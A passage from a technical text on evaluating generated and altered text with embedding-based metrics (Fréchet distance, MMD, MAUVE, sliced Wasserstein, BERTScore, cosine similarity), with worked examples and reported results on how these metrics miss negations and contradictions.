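The Fréchet distance compares only the means and covariances of the embeddings, even with unlimited text. This is a serious limitation if the embeddings form separate clusters, for example by topic.

Suppose half of a set of restaurant reviews are about the food and half about the service. An encoder with one feature puts every food review at 0 and every service review at 10, so the mean and standard deviation are both 5. A generator that muddles the two topics produces embeddings in a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation. The Fréchet distance is therefore 0, even though most of the generated reviews lie between the two clusters, where there are no real reviews.

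The distance also adds together different kinds of error. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* shows how to separate them. The Fréchet formula in effect moves each point x of the real Gaussian to a point T(x) of the generated one, as cheaply as possible. The contribution of a direction w, a vector of length 1 in the embedding space, is the average squared movement along it:

FD(w) = E[ (w · (x − T(x)))² ]

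The contributions from a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the whole distance. Suppose one direction represents how positive a review is, and the generator's mean is 0.5 too high, which contributes 0.25. Another direction represents the choice of dishes, and the generator has the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, which also contributes 0.25. The two faults need different remedies, but we cannot tell from the total of 0.5 that there are two.

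Lee and Kim, who developed the method, tested it on images, videos and proteins. They compared pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and got an FID of 14.6. The top direction out of 2,048 contributed 24.0% of this, and the top three together contributed 30.3%. The first mostly reflected how simple the composition was, as the generated pictures tended to show a single subject and COCO's were more cluttered. The second mixed brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor setting. Along it, the means matched, but the generated pictures had 0.56 times the variance of the real ones.

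This helped to explain why running the generator for more steps made FID worse even though it improved the pictures according to ImageReward, which rates images individually. Two-thirds of the increase in FID lay along the first direction. The pictures were moving further from COCO's cluttered scenes, which does not necessarily make them worse.

The method needs only means and covariances, so it would also work on sentence embeddings. The evaluator would have to find out what each direction represents, perhaps by comparing long and short texts or texts on different topics.

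### Maximum mean discrepancy and energy distance

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares individual pairs of embeddings and does not need a covariance. The evaluator chooses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two embeddings are, and calculates the average similarity within each set and between the sets:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

X and X′ are independent generated texts, and Y and Y′ are independent real ones. If the two sets have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is 0. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A larger width σ makes it fall more slowly.

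Suppose a generator writes only food reviews, all at 0, and the width σ is 5. Two food reviews have a similarity of 1, while a food review and a service review have a similarity of 0.135. The average similarity is 1 among the generated reviews and 0.568 among the real ones. It is also 0.568 between the two sets, because half of the real reviews are about food. MMD² is therefore 1 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.568 ≈ 0.43. With a width of 100, the two topics would look almost identical and MMD² would be only 0.0025, so scores computed with different widths are not comparable.

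MMD² has a simple unbiased estimator, which leaves out the comparison of each text with itself. The estimate can be slightly negative, which allows positive and negative errors to cancel on average. It is still noisy when the sample is small.

Bińkowski and colleagues applied MMD to Inception features and named the result the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). On the CIFAR-10 comparison, KID was already close to 0 with 2,000 images per sample, when FID was still large. On photographs of bedrooms, real test images had an FID of 2.49 but a KID of 0.000. To avoid choosing a width, they used a fixed kernel:

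k(x, y) = ( x · y / d + 1 )³

Here d is the number of features. Because of the cube, KID compares skewness, or lopsidedness, as well as means and covariances. It would still fail to detect the generator that muddles food and service, because the two clusters and the bell curve are all symmetrical. A Gaussian kernel with a width of 5 gives a small but nonzero MMD² of about 0.04.

The energy distance uses ordinary distances instead of similarities:

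D = E‖X − Y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖ − ½ E‖Y − Y′‖

The energy distance is high when texts from different sets lie further apart than texts from the same set. For the generator that writes only food reviews, the average distance is 5 between the sets, 5 within the real set and 0 within the generated set, so D = 5 − 5/2 − 0/2 = 2.5. The energy distance is a form of MMD with a particular kernel. It has no kernel width to set, although rescaling the embeddings still changes the score.

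The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so MMD becomes slow on large collections. Bińkowski and colleagues recommend averaging the results from several small samples, and their KID scores used 100 samples of 1,000 images. The Fréchet distance is slower when embeddings are long, because it requires a matrix square root. On one set of image captions, Chan and colleagues measured 13 minutes for MMD, 39 for the Fréchet distance and 295 for MAUVE.

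### MAUVE

Krishna Pillutla and colleagues introduced MAUVE in 2021. It replaces each text's embedding with the number of the cluster it belongs to, then compares how often real and generated texts fall into each cluster. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, followed these steps:

1. They took 5,000 real and 5,000 generated texts and embedded each one with GPT-2 XL, using the vector at the last word.
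2. They shortened the vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and kept enough directions to preserve 90% of the variance.
3. They sorted all 10,000 vectors into 500 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre.
4. They counted the share of real texts (p) and generated texts (q) in each cluster, after adding one to every count so that no share was zero.

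MAUVE then compares both lists of shares with a mixture of the two, r = λp + (1 − λ)q. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture changes from all generated to all real. Each value of λ gives one point on a curve:

( exp(−s KL(q || r)), exp(−s KL(p || r)) )

The first coordinate is low when generated texts fall into clusters that are rare in the mixture, and the second is low when real texts do. The constant s, here 5, spreads out the scores. MAUVE is the area under the curve. It ranges from near 0 for completely separate collections to 1 for identical ones.

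For the generator that writes only food reviews, with one cluster per topic and no adjustment to the counts, p is (0.5, 0.5) and q is (1, 0). The area is about 0.28. It would be the same if the service reviews were at 1 or 1,000 instead of 10, because MAUVE does not depend on the distances between clusters or on any differences within a cluster.

The number of clusters therefore strongly affects MAUVE. Suppose a generator writes equal numbers of food and service reviews, but an odd style puts the food reviews at −5 and the service reviews at 15. With two clusters, each topic's real and generated reviews share a cluster, and MAUVE is 1. With four, no real review shares a cluster with a generated one, and MAUVE drops to 0.004.

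Sampling error affects this score too. With 5,000 texts and 500 clusters, an average cluster contains only ten texts from each side, and chance often changes that count by about three. *SOL* tested one language model with different numbers of texts and clusters. With the usual one cluster for every ten texts, the score was still changing at 5,000 texts.

### Why MAUVE works

In theory, the curve compares the probabilities of whole texts under the generator and in real writing. Nobody can calculate it directly, so the clusters are supposed to provide an approximation. Pimentel and colleagues show that the approximation is poor. The KL divergence between texts splits into two parts:

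KL(texts) = KL(clusters) + KL(texts within clusters)

MAUVE measures only the clusters, so it leaves out the second part, which is never negative. To find out how much this matters, they estimated the probabilities that four GPT-2 models assigned to their own texts. Estimates from the clusters were negatively correlated with the true probabilities, while those from a simple model that counts sequences of up to five words had a strong positive correlation.

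But all five divergences that Pimentel and colleagues tried, including MAUVE's, agreed more closely with human ratings when they used clusters instead of estimated text probabilities. Two older divergences did slightly better than MAUVE's curve. The researchers conclude that MAUVE's success comes from the clusters of embeddings. The comparison covers only eight systems, so the small differences between divergences are weak evidence, but the overall result fits the later finding that the encoder matters more than the distance.

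They also altered real web articles to see which changes affected the cluster-based scores. Shuffling the words or removing common function words changed the scores a great deal. Swapping the first halves of different articles also had a noticeable effect, so the clusters capture some coherence. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect. The texts without these words were closer to real text than GPT-2 XL's output was by every cluster-based divergence, and cutting texts to a third of their length worsened the score more than removing these words did.

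Pimentel and colleagues suggest that ignoring such surface errors may help when comparing good generators, which rarely make them. Ignoring them also makes it possible to cheat the metric. All five divergences ranked the alterations in the same order, which is more evidence that the curve is not essential.

### Sliced Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein-2 distance can be computed without assuming that the data are Gaussian. With a single feature and samples of equal size, the evaluator sorts both lists of values, pairs them in order, and averages the squared differences. If the real reviews are at 0, 0, 10 and 10 and the generated ones are all at 0, the differences are 0, 0, 10 and 10, and the squared distance is 50. For the generator that muddles food and service, the squared distance is about 10, while the Fréchet formula gives 0.

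Sorting does not work directly with thousands of features. The sliced Wasserstein distance instead projects the embeddings onto many random directions, sorts the values along each one and averages the results. SOL, which Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues introduced in 2026, goes further and keeps a separate vector for every token instead of a single embedding for the text. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns each text into a cloud of vectors, one per token.
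2. SOL projects the cloud onto a random direction and sorts the values, which gives a curve for each text.
3. It multiplies the curve by a random function and adds up the result, which leaves one number per text.
4. It sorts the numbers for the real and generated texts, pairs them and averages the squared differences.
5. It repeats this for many random directions and functions, averages the results, takes the square root and multiplies by a constant that depends on the length of the vectors.

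SOL uses every token, so it detects the early damage that last-token MAUVE misses. Sorting discards the order of the tokens, but each token's vector already depends on the surrounding words. Kornhardt and colleagues prove that SOL is zero only for identical collections, provided the language model never gives two different texts the same final vector.

They tested whether SOL detects mode collapse by gradually replacing 3,000 real web texts with copies of a single one. As the collection became more repetitive, generative perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9 and average token entropy stayed at about 5.44, but SOL rose sharply. In a second test, which began with news articles about world affairs and sport, SOL rose both when they removed the sports articles and when they added two new topics.

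The baseline is also low. With 5,000 texts on each side, real web text scored 2.066, less than a tenth of the 22.207 scored by an ordinary language model. The best diffusion model scored 18.966. The ratio is not directly comparable with Cífka and colleagues', because the two metrics have different scales. SOL was more stable than MAUVE as the sample size changed. Once the vectors are ready, the distance takes about a second to compute with 1,024 random directions and 1,024 functions.

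### Separating fidelity from diversity

All of these distances combine fidelity and diversity in one number. Precision and recall were an earlier attempt to separate them. Precision is the share of generated texts inside the region occupied by real texts, and recall is the share of real texts inside the region occupied by generated ones. To define each region, an evaluator draws a ball around each text in the set, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in that set, and combines the balls.

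Precision and recall can give misleading results for text. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) varied p in nucleus sampling, which chooses each word from the smallest group of likely words whose probabilities add up to p. Earlier work suggests that a p between 0.9 and 0.95 gives the most human-like text and that p = 1 gives the most diverse. MAUVE gave the expected result, but p = 1 was the most human-like according to precision, and p = 0.9 best matched human diversity according to recall.

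*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, by Wang, Manole and colleagues, instead measures how far one collection must be moved to match the other. It first summarises each collection as a set of weighted points, which can be topic clusters or single texts. The nearest-neighbour cost N is the average distance from a generated point to the closest real one. The full transport cost W also moves every generated point to a real one, but requires each real point to receive exactly its own weight. W is therefore at least as large as N, and the difference is the extra distance needed to cover the whole reference corpus.

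fidelity = exp( −N / κ )

diversity = exp( −(W − N) / κ )

fidelity × diversity = exp( −W / κ )

κ is the average distance between two random points of the reference corpus, which makes scores from different corpora easier to compare. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

In the restaurant example, κ is 5, because two random real reviews are equally likely to be 0 or 10 apart. If the generator writes only food reviews, each one lies on a real review, so N = 0 and fidelity is 1. Full transport must move half of them a distance of 10 to fill the service cluster, so W = 5 and diversity is exp(−1), or 0.37.

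The generator with the odd style, at −5 and 15, has the opposite fault. Each review is 5 away from the nearest real one, and full transport moves it no farther than that. Fidelity is 0.37 and diversity is 1, so the product is 0.37, the same as for the other generator. The table also includes the generator that muddles the two topics.

| Metric | Only food reviews | Both topics, odd style | Topics muddled |
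|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| MMD² (Gaussian kernel, width 5) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Energy distance | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.51 |
| MAUVE (two clusters) | 0.28 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared Wasserstein-2 distance | 50 | 25 | 10.1 |
| Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Diversity | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The energy distance gives the first two generators the same score, and MMD² nearly does.

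Diversity also depends on proportions, which recall in principle does not. If 99% of the generated reviews were about food and 1% about service, the generated region would still cover both topics, so recall would be perfect, but diversity would be only 0.38. In practice the difference is smaller, because recall estimated with the nearest-neighbour method also depends on proportions. Wang and colleagues got similar results from both pairs of metrics on Wikipedia text.

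### Tests on topics and mathematics problems

To check that the two scores measure different things, Wang and colleagues used M2D2, a collection of texts labelled by subject. They made ten groups of ten subjects, five from academic papers and five from Wikipedia. In each group, they used half of the text on all ten subjects as the reference corpus and the other half to build collections that covered one subject, then two, and so on up to ten.

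Diversity rose with the number of subjects in all ten groups, by between 0.013 and 0.025 per subject. Fidelity should have stayed the same, since every text belonged to a subject in the reference corpus. It changed by at most 0.0054 per subject, and the trend was statistically significant in only two groups. Replacing the reference subjects one at a time with unrelated ones lowered fidelity by just under 0.01 per subject.

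In their second test, Wang and colleagues checked whether diversity matters for training data. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems written by people. For each of seven collections, they selected between 0.1% and 10% of GSM8K's training problems as seeds and had GPT-4.1 write variations on them. They used more variations per seed when there were fewer seeds, from 999 down to 9, so the collections were about the same size. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on each collection and measured its accuracy on GSM8K's test problems.

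They generated one variation of every training problem for the reference corpus. If they had used the original problems, the difference between human and machine style would have affected the scores. They compared individual texts because the embeddings formed no clear clusters.

Diversity had a correlation of 0.973 with test accuracy. Fidelity had a correlation of −0.670, which was not statistically significant with only seven collections. The experiment varied only the number of seeds, so anything else that rises with that number, including the number itself, could correlate with accuracy just as well as diversity did. It is not yet known whether the score can predict which of two collections from different methods will be better for training.

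These metrics also depend on sample size. Adding real texts can only bring the nearest one closer, so fidelity rises with the size of the reference corpus even if the generator stays the same. Wang and colleagues therefore included a baseline from unseen real texts in the M2D2 experiments.

### What to report

A reported score should come with enough detail for someone else to reproduce it and judge its size. The report should name the exact encoder model, the layer, and any prompt, and explain how the token vectors are combined into one. For MMD it should also give the kernel and its width, and for MAUVE the number of clusters and the constant s.

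The score should compare equal numbers of real and generated texts, with that number reported next to it. Text length also matters, as does any limit at which the encoder cuts texts off. If real and generated texts differ in length, a second score on texts cut to the same length shows how much of the gap remains.

The baseline should be computed from real text with the same encoder, sample size and length limit. An evaluator can estimate the spread by drawing new samples from the generator or by using the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing texts. Wang and colleagues used 500 bootstrap samples for each interval on M2D2. Either method measures only the variation due to the choice of texts. To claim that one training method is better than another, the evaluator also has to train each model several times.

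Cífka and colleagues' results meet most of these requirements, but their table omits the spread of the scores. Three of their autoencoders scored 0.6622, 0.6632 and 0.6635, and without a spread, readers can't tell whether that order would hold for a new sample of sentences.

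## Judging altered text

Many systems change an existing text instead of writing a new one. A paraphraser rewords a sentence, a style-transfer system might turn a rude reply into a polite one, and researchers make small edits to test how other models react. An evaluator has to check whether the altered text still means the same as its source and whether it still reads like natural writing.

### Fluent sentences with the wrong meaning

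A system can do well on one of these checks and fail the other. Cífka and colleagues showed this by having eight of their autoencoders reconstruct news sentences. Three raters scored each of 200 reconstructions per model for fluency and relevance on five-point scales. For fluency, 1 meant gibberish and 5 meant a natural sentence. For relevance, 1 meant unrelated to the original, 3 meant a reasonably good paraphrase, and 5 meant the same meaning.

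Of the eight models, one variational autoencoder scored highest for fluency (3.87) and lowest for relevance (1.39). Its output read fairly well, compared with 4.42 for real news sentences, but had almost nothing to do with the input. The model that best kept the meaning scored 3.54 for relevance and 3.71 for fluency.

In one test, for example, the models wrote a series of sentences leading from one news sentence, "A woman is accused of leaving her children at home", to another. The variational autoencoder's series began with "A woman is accused of stealing a trio of fireworks", while another autoencoder's first sentence reproduced the original exactly. The variational autoencoder spreads each sentence over a large region of its vector space, and these regions overlap heavily. It can therefore write a passable sentence from almost any point but often cannot recover the one it started from.

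### Why a corpus-level distance cannot check meaning

Suppose a paraphraser rewords 1,000 restaurant reviews perfectly, and someone then shuffles the outputs so that each review is paired with a random one. On average, only one review will still have its own paraphrase. But the collection contains the same texts, so their embeddings have the same mean, covariance, clusters and pairwise similarities. The text Fréchet distance, MAUVE and MMD therefore don't change.

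The variational autoencoder was the worst at preserving meaning, yet it had the lowest Fréchet distance of any autoencoder, 0.656, when Cífka and colleagues had their models write new sentences. The model that best preserved meaning had a distance of 1.143. These distances come from new sentences, not reconstructions, but an evaluator who used them to choose a paraphraser would have picked the variational autoencoder.

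An evaluator can partly solve this problem by encoding each source together with its output, as the dialogue version of the metric does with questions and replies. But this would require a reference corpus of human paraphrases with their sources, and the score would still not show which outputs are faulty.

### Cosine similarity and one added "not"

The more direct approach is to compare each altered text with its own source. The evaluator encodes both and calculates the cosine similarity of their embeddings, u and v:

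cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. The system's score is the average over all pairs, and shuffling the outputs would lower it.

Two sentences can have a high cosine similarity but different meanings. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and a simple negation. People had rated the paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", 0.96 out of 1 for similarity of meaning to the original. With the encoder gte-base, the paraphrase had a cosine similarity to the original of 0.82, and the negation had 0.94. Of the nine encoders that Cao tried on this example, eight placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase, and one gave a tie.

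This example is harder than most. Cao repeated the comparison on a large set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. For pairs rated between 0.8 and 1, eight recent encoders placed a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation in 77% of cases on average. For looser paraphrases, rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer about half the time.

Long texts make the problem worse, because one word is a smaller part of the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) tests a 44-word sentence about research grants with the encoder SONAR. The similarity to the original was 0.96 after "may" was changed to "may very well", but 0.98 after the sentence was negated. An evaluator relying on these scores would conclude that the harmless addition changed the meaning more than the negation did.

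### When wording hides meaning

The cause lies partly in how people write. Reversing a sentence's meaning usually takes one or two words, whereas a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly all of them. Frias (2026) measured this in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" share four of five words, so their index is 0.8. In Frias's texts, reversals had an average index of about 0.72 with the original, compared with 0.06 for complete rewrites that kept the meaning.

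When Frias compared these reversals with these rewrites, cosine similarity did worse than guessing. In 13 of 18 comparisons, covering nine encoder set-ups and two tasks, every reversal scored higher than every faithful rewrite. Frias then compared reversals with paraphrases that shared as many words with the original as the reversals did. For the two best encoders, a randomly chosen paraphrase scored higher than a randomly chosen reversal 79% to 90% of the time. So the embeddings contain information about the reversal, but differences in wording can outweigh it. Each comparison used only ten pairs of each kind, so the percentages are rough.

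A larger test in *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) supports this explanation. It used pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit that changed a fact, most often a number. Banerjee and Usbeck paraphrased each sentence by machine-translating it into German and back, and kept only paraphrases that preserved every number and capitalised word. The encoder placed the contradicting sentence closer to the paraphrase than the agreeing one in just 1.2% of 3,932 cases. Banerjee and Usbeck count this as a failure because they want to search for contradictions, but it is a success for someone checking a paraphrase. The two candidate sentences were almost identical, so the changed fact had a good chance of determining which was closer.

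An evaluator rarely has a convenient second candidate for comparison. With one source and one output, the evaluator must decide whether a similarity of, say, 0.94 is high enough, and that depends on how much of the wording has changed.

Banerjee and Usbeck also explain why cosine similarity cannot single out contradictions. In their example, "The town had 1,200 residents in 2010" and a paraphrase of it both contradict a sentence that gives the figure as 1,400. If an encoder placed contradictions close together, both sentences would be close to the third and therefore to each other, so sentences that agree would also have high similarity. If it placed contradictions far apart, low similarity would not distinguish a contradiction from a sentence about something else.

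### BERTScore

BERTScore compares individual tokens instead of whole-sentence embeddings. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed it to compare machine translations and image captions with human-written references, but an evaluator can also use it to compare an altered text with its source. It works as follows:

1. BERT or a similar model produces a vector for every token in both texts. Each vector depends on the surrounding words.
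2. Each source token is matched with the most similar token in the altered text, by cosine similarity. The average of these similarities is the recall, R.
3. Each token in the altered text is matched with the most similar source token. The average is the precision, P.
4. The final score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

An optional weighting gives rare words more influence on the averages.

BERTScore was meant to fix the reliance of BLEU and similar metrics on exact wording. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares more words with the reference. BERTScore compares token vectors, so it can match "foreign" with "imported".

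Scores that match words by embedding similarity can still rate a reversal of meaning above a paraphrase. Suppose the source is "The soup was good" and the altered text is "The soup was not good". For illustration, assume that each shared word has a similarity of 0.95 with its counterpart and that the best match for "not" is 0.60. Recall is 0.95, because every source word has a good match. Precision is (4 × 0.95 + 0.60) / 5 = 0.88, and F1 is 0.91. If the paraphrase "The broth tasted delicious" has an average match of 0.86 in both directions, it scores lower than the reversal. The penalty for adding "not" shrinks in longer sentences. With the same similarities, a 20-word source would give an F1 of 0.94.

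Numbers cause similar problems. *FinNuE* (2025) tested BERTScore on financial sentences with altered figures. With BERT, the version with the closest figure scored higher than the version with the farthest in 92% of cases when the changes were random, and in 83% when they followed rules, so BERTScore does respond to numbers within one sentence. Its scores were much less consistent across sentences, where a 2% deviation in "revenue rose 50%" should count about as much as one in "margins reached 15%". Applying one pass mark to every sentence is therefore risky.

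Raw BERTScores also fall in a narrow range. To make them easier to read, Zhang and colleagues subtract b, the average score of random sentence pairs, and divide by 1 − b. If b is 0.85, a raw score of 0.91 becomes 0.40. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of texts, so a reversal that scored higher than a paraphrase still does.

### Setting a threshold from human ratings

Researchers can change an image's pixels by amounts too small for people to see, but even a single changed word in a text is visible and can reverse the meaning. The cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable changes to text therefore has to come from people's judgements of meaning.

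In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined whether reviews altered automatically by two existing systems kept their original meaning. Raters saw both versions of each review and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers required an average of at least 4, or "agree". The two systems averaged 3.28 and 2.70, although their designers had intended them to preserve meaning.

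Morris and colleagues warn against asking raters how "similar" two texts are, because people may call sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if the meaning has changed. Cosine similarity has the same flaw, so such ratings could not be used to correct it.

To choose a minimum cosine similarity for altered texts, the researchers tested thresholds of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 examples per threshold. At 0.98, raters agreed on average that the meaning was intact. With this threshold, the average ratings for three collections of reviews were 4.06, 3.94 and 4.18.

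Even with an average of 4, some altered texts could have changed the meaning. The raters also often disagreed. At the 0.98 level, an average of only 5.6 of the ten raters chose the most common answer for a pair.

The figure of 0.98 also applies only to the encoder that Morris and colleagues used, a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge similarity, because the range of scores differs between encoders. Cao found that the E5 models gave similarities between 0.6 and 1 even to pairs that people considered almost unrelated. A threshold can also fail on new kinds of edit. The negated sentence about research grants scored 0.98 with SONAR, so a cut-off of 0.98 would have accepted it.

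Frias describes a software check whose threshold did not suit its texts. It was supposed to raise an alarm if a rewritten instruction had a similarity below 0.60 to the original, but it missed all 56 changes that altered the meaning, because their similarities ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997. One of them changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness and scored 0.96. Raising the threshold would not have helped much, since faithful rewrites scored in a similar range, from 0.869 to 0.993. Even the best threshold in hindsight had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful rewrites) below 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5.

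Morris and colleagues tested naturalness separately by mixing original and altered film reviews and asking people which were which. The altered reviews had passed the meaning check, but raters were still right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 58.8% for texts produced under the stricter rules, which included a grammar check.

### Training an encoder to notice negation

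Another remedy is to change the encoder. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to write four negated and two hedged versions of each of 31,000 sentences. A hedged version adds uncertainty, such as by adding "probably". They then fine-tuned the encoder MPNet to place each sentence close to its hedged versions and far from its negations.

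The table shows cosine similarities with the sentence "Global warming is real."

| Meaning of the compared sentence | MPNet | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is certainly real | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| The evidence for global warming is too weak | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Global warming is a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |

Before fine-tuning, the hoax sentence was the closest of the three. Afterwards, the sentences' order of closeness matched their meaning. The average score on four negation tests rose from 32.1 to 54.2, while the average on 56 general datasets fell only from 58.8 to 57.1. Some of the general tasks had larger losses, with retrieval falling from 43.1 to 35.8 and clustering from 43.7 to 36.9. MAUVE depends on clustering, so an encoder that is better at checking individual paraphrases may be worse for comparing collections.

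The training also depends on a choice about which sentences count as having the same meaning. Truong and colleagues treated "I will probably go to school" as close to "I will go to school", which is reasonable if the main concern is negation. In instructions, though, a loss of certainty can matter a lot. The check Frias audited did worse on edits such as changing "must" to "should" than on negation, and these were among the edits it handled worst.

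Another method leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the features that best separate paraphrases from negations. Cao found that this raised the share of correct choices from 77.3% to 81.9% but lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings by about one point. The user can switch the weights off for other tasks.

Replacing cosine similarity with a classifier trained to recognise entailment and contradiction seems even more promising, but Frias's small test was discouraging. The classifier had a 0.83 probability of ranking a faithful rewrite above an unfaithful one on the first set of texts, but only 0.53 on a second set, written separately. Evaluators should test any method on edits from a different source before relying on it.

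### CHORD's test on edited passages

Corpus-level distances cannot compare a text with its source, but they can help check whether altered texts still read like natural writing. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* tested this for several metrics, including CHORD, which compares embeddings from a language model prompted to consider coherence. The paper damaged 500 passages from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit, each at least four sentences long, in nine ways and used a harmless paraphrase of the same passages as the control.

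The edits were small. For a contradiction, one sentence was changed to conflict with another in the passage. In one causal reversal, "You may opt out at any time" became "You may opt in at any time". In one topic drift, a speaker praised "chess strategy" instead of "physical education".

Since the metrics have different scales, Liu and colleagues converted every score to the same unit:

z = (s − μ₀) / σ₀

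The score is (s − μ₀) / σ₀, where s is the distance between the edited passages and a reference corpus of human writing. The baseline comes from drawing two separate samples of human text 200 times and measuring the distance between them each time. μ₀ is the average of these distances and σ₀ is their standard deviation. If human samples differ by 2.0 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, a set of edited passages at a distance of 2.5 scores 5. A score near 0 means the metric cannot distinguish the edited passages from ordinary human text.

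The table gives results for the strongest version of each edit. For edits that a language model wrote, the strongest version has up to three rewritten sentences per passage. The MMD column uses MiniLM embeddings.

| Edit | Made by | Fréchet BERT Distance | MAUVE (GPT-2) | MMD (MiniLM) | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | Language model | 0.2 | 27.3 | −0.3 | 6.0 |
| Causal reversal | Language model | 0.2 | 23.1 | 0.0 | 25.6 |
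| Contradiction | Language model | 0.2 | 27.6 | 0.0 | 84.3 |
| Topic drift | Language model | 0.5 | 18.9 | 4.9 | 79.7 |
| Broken transition | Language model | 0.8 | 21.0 | 33.3 | 331 |
| Reordered sentences | Fixed rule | 1.0 | 24.5 | −0.3 | 358 |
| Shuffled words | Fixed rule | 9.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 740 |
| Repeated sentences | Fixed rule | 60.7 | 56.5 | 18.9 | 857 |
| Sentences from other documents | Fixed rule | 12.5 | 44.9 | 62.5 | 1,082 |
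| Sentences from diffusion models | Fixed rule | 24.5 | 35.8 | 69.5 | 1,150 |

The Fréchet BERT Distance and MAUVE both fail to detect contradictions. The Fréchet distance barely responds to them, and its score of 0.2 is well within the normal variation between human samples. MAUVE responds strongly, at 27.6, but it responds almost as strongly to the paraphrase, at 27.3. Without the paraphrase as a control, MAUVE would have seemed good at finding contradictions.

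MAUVE may be reacting to traces of the language model that did the rewriting. When only one sentence per passage was changed, the language model's five kinds of edit scored between 17.4 and 32.2, while the mildest versions of the rule-based edits scored at most 14.7. Rewriting more sentences with the language model did not reliably raise the score.

CHORD responded more to all nine kinds of damage than to the paraphrase. Its weakest result was for causal reversal. With one reversed sentence per passage, its score was 6.5, too close to the 6.0 for the most heavily paraphrased passages to count as a detection. Large values in the lower rows, such as 1,150, mean only that the distance was far outside the variation between human samples. The text that scored 1,150 was not necessarily 14 times as bad as text with contradictions.

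An LLM judge using the same language model as CHORD also detected all nine kinds of damage. It rated each passage's coherence from 0 to 10, and Liu and colleagues converted the change in the average rating to the same unit as CHORD's scores. Contradictions scored 16.2 and paraphrases 0.3. CHORD's margin over the paraphrase was larger, but the judge's ratings hardly changed after harmless rewriting, and the judge also gives a rating for each passage.

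The evidence is somewhat weaker because a language model, Qwen3-30B, wrote these edits. It belongs to the same family as the model inside CHORD, so CHORD's scores might have reflected that family's writing habits. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the edits with a Mistral model. Contradictions scored 151, causal reversals 90.5 and paraphrases 9.5, which makes that explanation unlikely.

Some of CHORD's response might still come from a style that machine-written contradictions share, rather than from the conflict within the passage. Banerjee and Usbeck examined three collections used to test searches for contradictions, two of which consisted of passages written by GPT-4. In those two, a single feature of a passage's vector separated contradictions from paraphrases almost perfectly, without comparing them with the text they contradicted. The contradictions tended to contain more denials,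 for example. Human-written contradictions would be a better test.

Even a perfect coherence metric would fail to detect a consistent change of meaning. If an editor changed a town's population from 1,200 to 1,400 throughout a passage, the result would be as coherent as the original, and only a comparison with the source could reveal the error.

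## What human readers judge, and how well the metrics agree

Readers decide what counts as fluent, sensible or natural text, so no metric can show that a sentence reads well if everyone who knows the language finds it awkward. Sentence embeddings are a substitute for readers' judgments, and they are useful only if texts that people would judge differently have different embeddings. Researchers therefore check the metrics against human ratings.

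Whether a text seems natural also depends on the situation. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) compared seven language models with people in five registers, which are varieties of language suited to a situation, such as news reports or conversation. They counted 67 features of vocabulary and grammar in each text and calculated the MMD between the human and generated counts. Every model's texts differed from the human ones, and the closest model varied by register. They warn that a text can be correct in content and still seem unnatural if it does not follow the patterns of its register. A rater who sees a single sentence without knowing whether it came from a news story or a chat has to guess which patterns apply.

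Human ratings are expensive, and combining them with an automatic metric saves little money. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, call the average of human judgements the unbiased gold standard and note that automatic metrics correlate poorly with it. They built an estimator that uses a metric's scores to cancel some of the chance variation in a small set of human ratings. They proved that the estimator is optimal, but it cut the cost of evaluating summaries and answers to questions by only 7–13%. The saving depends on how well the metric predicts the ratings of individual texts. Even if raters were perfectly consistent, a metric with a correlation of 0.3 with their ratings would reduce the number of ratings needed by only 0.3², or 9%.

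### What a reader of single texts cannot judge

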